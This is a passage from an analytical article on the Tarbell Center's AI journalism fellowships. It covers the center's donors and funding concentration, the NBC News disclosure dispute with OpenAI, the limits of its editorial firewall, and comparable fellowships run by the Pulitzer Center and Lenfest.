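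In its appeal for 2024, the center estimated a 60% chance that at least one in five of that year's fellows would be covering AI at a major newsroom five years later. It defined a major newsroom as one with at least five million monthly readers, and it counted fellows as covering AI if the subject made up at least a fifth of their writing. This test is stricter than the one behind the 42% figure because it requires fellows to stay on the subject for years, and nobody can apply it to the 2024 cohort until about 2029.

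## Who funds the center and whether it affects the coverage

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has provided almost nine-tenths of the center's recorded funding. Manifund's Trace database lists $25,993,457 in grants and donations between 2022 and 2026, including $23.1 million from Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Amount | Share | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% | 5 |
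| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8.1% | 3 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% | 1 |
| Six donors through Manifund (since refunded) | $28,650 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | $10,543 | under 0.1% | 1 |

Donors other than Coefficient have given $2.9 million in total, less than half of the extra $6.4 million the center wanted for 2026 alone. The center could not run at anything close to its present size without Coefficient. More money from other donors would reduce that dependence, but Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, wrote that he was not a fan of charities trying very hard to find other donors. He called it a sort of tragedy of the commons, presumably because other AI safety groups want the same donors' money.

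Trace is incomplete. A civic technology directory names seven more donors, including ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but gives no amounts. Funders also revise their figures. Open Philanthropy's grant page listed a 2023 grant to Training for Good for the fellowship at $575,000. A later copy of the grant record lists it at $999,000, which is $424,000 more, and dates the change to February 2025.

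The center's disclosures are less precise than Trace but mostly consistent with it. According to the Washington Examiner, the center reported receiving between $100,000 and $1 million each from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. Tallinn's latest grant, $807,000 in September 2026, came through that fund. His two earlier grants total $1.3 million, which is above the range, so one of them may have come after the Examiner's article or through another channel.

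On 24 September 2026 the Tarbell Center announced that it had returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund and would stop raising money there, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm central to the FTX fraud, and pleaded guilty to her part in it. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. The refund was about a thousandth of the center's recorded funding, so it is weak evidence of how the center would treat a funder it depends on.

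### What the funders believe

Coefficient gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Moskovitz signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The foundation's spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, gave Tani a milder position, saying that AI could speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks. Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, where three of the first five full-time fellows worked.

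Open Philanthropy described its 2023 grant to the fellowship as part of its effort to grow "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", and mentioned journalism only as the fellows' occupation. Manifund lists the center under AI safety fieldbuilding and "AI governance, policy, and advocacy", though the center denies being an advocacy group. These descriptions do not bind a reporter at Bloomberg, but they suggest that donors hoped for more than good journalism.

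The smaller funders hold similar views. Tallinn, who helped build Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that strengthen effective altruism.

Some donors may also have a financial interest. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Critics who think safety rules would protect Anthropic from competition therefore see a commercial motive in the funding. Tani reports that fellows have criticised both companies, which is some reassurance, but he doesn't say how often they criticised each.

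### The NBC News story

In early August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, one addressed to him and one to the organisation. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring transparency from AI developers. On 10 October Calvin accused OpenAI on X of trying to intimidate Encode while legislators were still debating the bill, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) covered the accusation the same day. Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025), an article for the news site Puck, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case.

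That month, NBC News published a Tarbell fellow's story on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics. The Future of Life Institute was one of the nonprofits in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the center had paid the author and that the institute had helped fund the center. NBC then added a disclosure to the article without drawing attention to the change. OpenAI declined to comment on the complaint to Tani, who reported it on 7 December.

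Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with the center thought OpenAI should have been examining itself rather than looking for a conspiracy.

Crosson is right that OpenAI's complaint, as Tani describes it, did not identify an error, but the company had found a real omission. The institute was an alleged target of OpenAI's tactics, so a reader would want to know that it had given money to the organisation paying the reporter. The center's own publication, Transformer, already had a rule for this. Its *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated a month before the NBC story, commits the site to disclosing the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. If NBC had followed the same rule from the start, OpenAI would have had much less to complain about.

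The added note was also rather narrow. As the Examiner describes it, NBC told readers about the institute, which has supplied 0.6% of the center's recorded funding. Coefficient has supplied 89% and also funds the institute, the Examiner reports. Readers would have learned more about the source of the fellow's salary if the note had named Coefficient.

I have seen no stronger claim than non-disclosure stand up here.

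 Neither Tani nor the Examiner reports any sign that the institute had a hand in the story, and the subject was newsworthy without it. Fortune and Puck, neither of them a known host at the time, covered the Encode subpoenas within days of Calvin's post. (Fortune has since become one of the center's partner newsrooms.)

### What the editorial firewall covers

The NBC dispute was part of a larger fight between people who want faster AI development and people who want more safeguards. Those who favour speed were already suspicious of fellowships. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, another recipient of Open Philanthropy money, was paying for AI fellows in Senate offices. The center's critics object that its donors have a position on AI, that outsiders pay the reporters, that newsrooms get free labour, and that the center chooses the people and topics.

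The center responds to concerns about donors by pointing to its editorial firewall, a rule that neither it nor its donors direct what supported journalists report. Bajekal likewise says Coefficient has no involvement in coverage decisions. Under Transformer's written policy, which is the most detailed, funders do not choose its stories, review them or influence their framing. Its staff may not own shares in companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Staff do not have to disclose friendships, which is a sizeable gap in a field where reporters, researchers and donors often meet socially.

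The critics have not produced an example of the center or a donor breaking the firewall. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, calls the center an "influence operation" but concedes that no public memo gives orders to reporters.

Outside pay matters less if the funder doesn't control the work. The host newsroom's editors assign and edit a fellow's stories, and they can end the arrangement, as Semafor did. This is a good safeguard for any single article, but it does less about a fellow's incentives. A fellow who hopes for another funded year or a later grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the center and knows what it cares about. But the fellow also needs to impress editors who might offer a permanent job, and they will mostly judge the reporting.

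Editors' control does little to answer the complaint about free labour. Suppose a newspaper can afford one new reporter and would choose one to cover health. If the center then supplies a reporter to cover AI, the newspaper will publish more about AI than its editors would have paid for, even if every article is fair. The center wants this result. In its 2025 appeal, it told donors it hoped that every major newsroom would have a dedicated team with a deep understanding of AI's "societal-scale risks", and that reporting on AI would be treated at least as urgently as climate change. Whether the extra coverage fills a gap or distorts the news depends on how important AI is, and the two sides disagree about that.

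Institutional grants, such as the two involving NPR, put more coverage at risk than fellowships do, because they can make a whole desk dependent on the center's money instead of one reporter. That includes the editors who are supposed to protect the reporting from funders.

### Choosing the people and the topics

The firewall does not apply to the center's choice of fellows. The center promises to judge applicants on their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology. Host newsrooms also interview candidates, but only those who have passed the center's own test and interview.

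How well someone understands AI is also hard to judge neutrally. The center told donors that journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its risks was one reason newsrooms cover the subject poorly, and that journalists were sceptical largely because they had not studied the evidence. An assessor who believes this could easily mistake a well-read sceptic for an ignorant one. The center also used to prefer applicants who were concerned about AI risk, including in the NBC fellow's cohort, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to ignore ideology.

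Dossier makes a similar argument about reporting grants. A panel of judges scores the applications, and the center's staff decide when the judges disagree. Dossier says that choosing which pitches to pay for is a form of editorial power, which the center uses before the articles are written. This is true, but it is equally true of every other funder of journalism. Dossier is less convincing when it presents an average of $7,600 per article as extravagant, because a grant may have to cover months of a freelancer's time as well as expenses.

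The center's published priorities also favor certain kinds of stories. In its call for the July 2026 round, reprinted in SEJ's *DEADLINE*, the center starts from the premise that AI companies and the policymakers regulating them deserve scrutiny. None of the six priority areas is specifically about AI's benefits to science or medicine, though a reporter could propose such a story as an explainer.

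Even if the center wanted to steer coverage, its ability to do so would be limited in practice. Bernath writes in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* that it is hard to tell which stories bear on extinction risk, so the center funds a lot of work on neighbouring subjects. He also admits that he is probably biased towards effective altruism. Such a bias could affect how a staff member judges applications, even if they follow the firewall perfectly.

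### Testing the Washington Examiner's review

The Examiner tried to show that the center's funding affected the coverage. It argued that many of the angles in the 2025 fellows' articles, which often dealt with safety and regulation, were popular with AI safety advocates in effective altruism. However, it did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who might also have written often about safety and regulation because both were major AI stories in 2025.

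The Examiner's list of topics is also too broad to show the donors' influence. It includes data centers' energy use and bigotry in AI models, which worry many people who think talk of extinction is a distraction. The newspaper adds that negative headlines attract more readers, which it sees as a further advantage for the donors' side. But attracting readers is also a reason for editors with no connection to the center to run negative stories about AI.

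A fair comparison would set fellows' AI stories against those that other reporters wrote for the same newsrooms in the same months. Readers who did not know which stories were by fellows would record each one's topic, tone and quoted sources. They would need to treat topic and tone separately, because a reporter can cover AI regulation often without favouring it. It would also help to know whether an editor assigned each story or the fellow proposed it.

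Even then, a difference might arise because the program changes how fellows report or because it selects people who already report that way. Comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place would help separate these explanations, especially if researchers also looked at both groups' articles from before the program. But the 2025 cohort had 16 fellows, so a study would probably have to combine several years to find anything but a large effect.

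The comparison would still miss the stories that exist only because the center paid for a reporter. To measure those, researchers would need to compare each newsroom's total AI coverage before, during and after a placement, and also look at similar newsrooms without a fellow. The Examiner may be right about the coverage, but its review does not show whether the program is slanted or produces the same kind of coverage as an ordinary AI beat.

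### Max Tani's verdict

Tani thinks well of the fellows' work and says OpenAI deserves strong scrutiny. But he suggests that editors "may want to think twice" before taking in journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view when trust in the media is at a record low. He counts the arrangement among the compromises that news organisations now make for money, such as taking a cut of the sales of products they recommend.

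His argument is about trust, so it doesn't depend on any story being slanted. A reader who learns of the funding from a company's complaint will be more suspicious than one who read about it under the byline. Prompt disclosure would address part of this concern, but some readers will distrust the arrangement however openly a newsroom describes it.

Tani disclosed Semafor's own failed placement. He also asked for an opinion from a specialist in nonprofit media ethics, who declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

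Many editors have evidently decided that the benefits are worth the risk. By October 2026 the center had many more partner newsrooms than when Tani gave his warning. When Tani reported on the $10 million fund that month, he still described the center as close to the AI safety movement.

### The Pulitzer Center and Lenfest fellowships

Other funders of AI journalism have opinions too. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists from five continents who will each receive up to $25,000 over ten months. The center complains that "Big Tech" is capturing the media through grants and pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives", and says it wants reporting on AI's real and current effects. Its fellows will investigate data centers and other infrastructure, surveillance, and the models that governments use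 to make decisions.

The Pulitzer Center is therefore at least as open about its outlook as the Tarbell Center. It also asks for a plan to get each investigation to the communities and policymakers who could use it, and the Tarbell Center does not appear to require one. The Pulitzer Center's funding is less concentrated, and its named supporters include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Omidyar Network and Luminate. Its grants are also smaller, and many recipients are freelancers or already have jobs, so it isn't supplying newsrooms with full-time staff. One of its new fellows works at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted a Tarbell fellow, so a newsroom can evidently take money from funders who disagree about extinction risk from AI.

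OpenAI also pays for people to work in newsrooms. It is giving another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI products, to the AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The program has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 American news organisations for two years each. At the Philadelphia Inquirer, for example, a fellow built a chatbot for searching the newspaper's archives.

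These fellows build tools rather than report on AI, so OpenAI has less opportunity to influence particular stories than a funder of reporters would. The danger is that a newsroom comes to rely on the money and products of a company it covers. Microsoft matched OpenAI's contribution to the first round, but OpenAI is the only funder of the new one. Lenfest refuses to fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing.

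Ben Werdmuller, who took part as ProPublica's senior director of technology, felt no pressure to relax the newsroom's caution about AI. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) describes himself as far from an AI fanboy and says he has no regrets. This is one participant's account, and he ran technology rather than editing stories about OpenAI.
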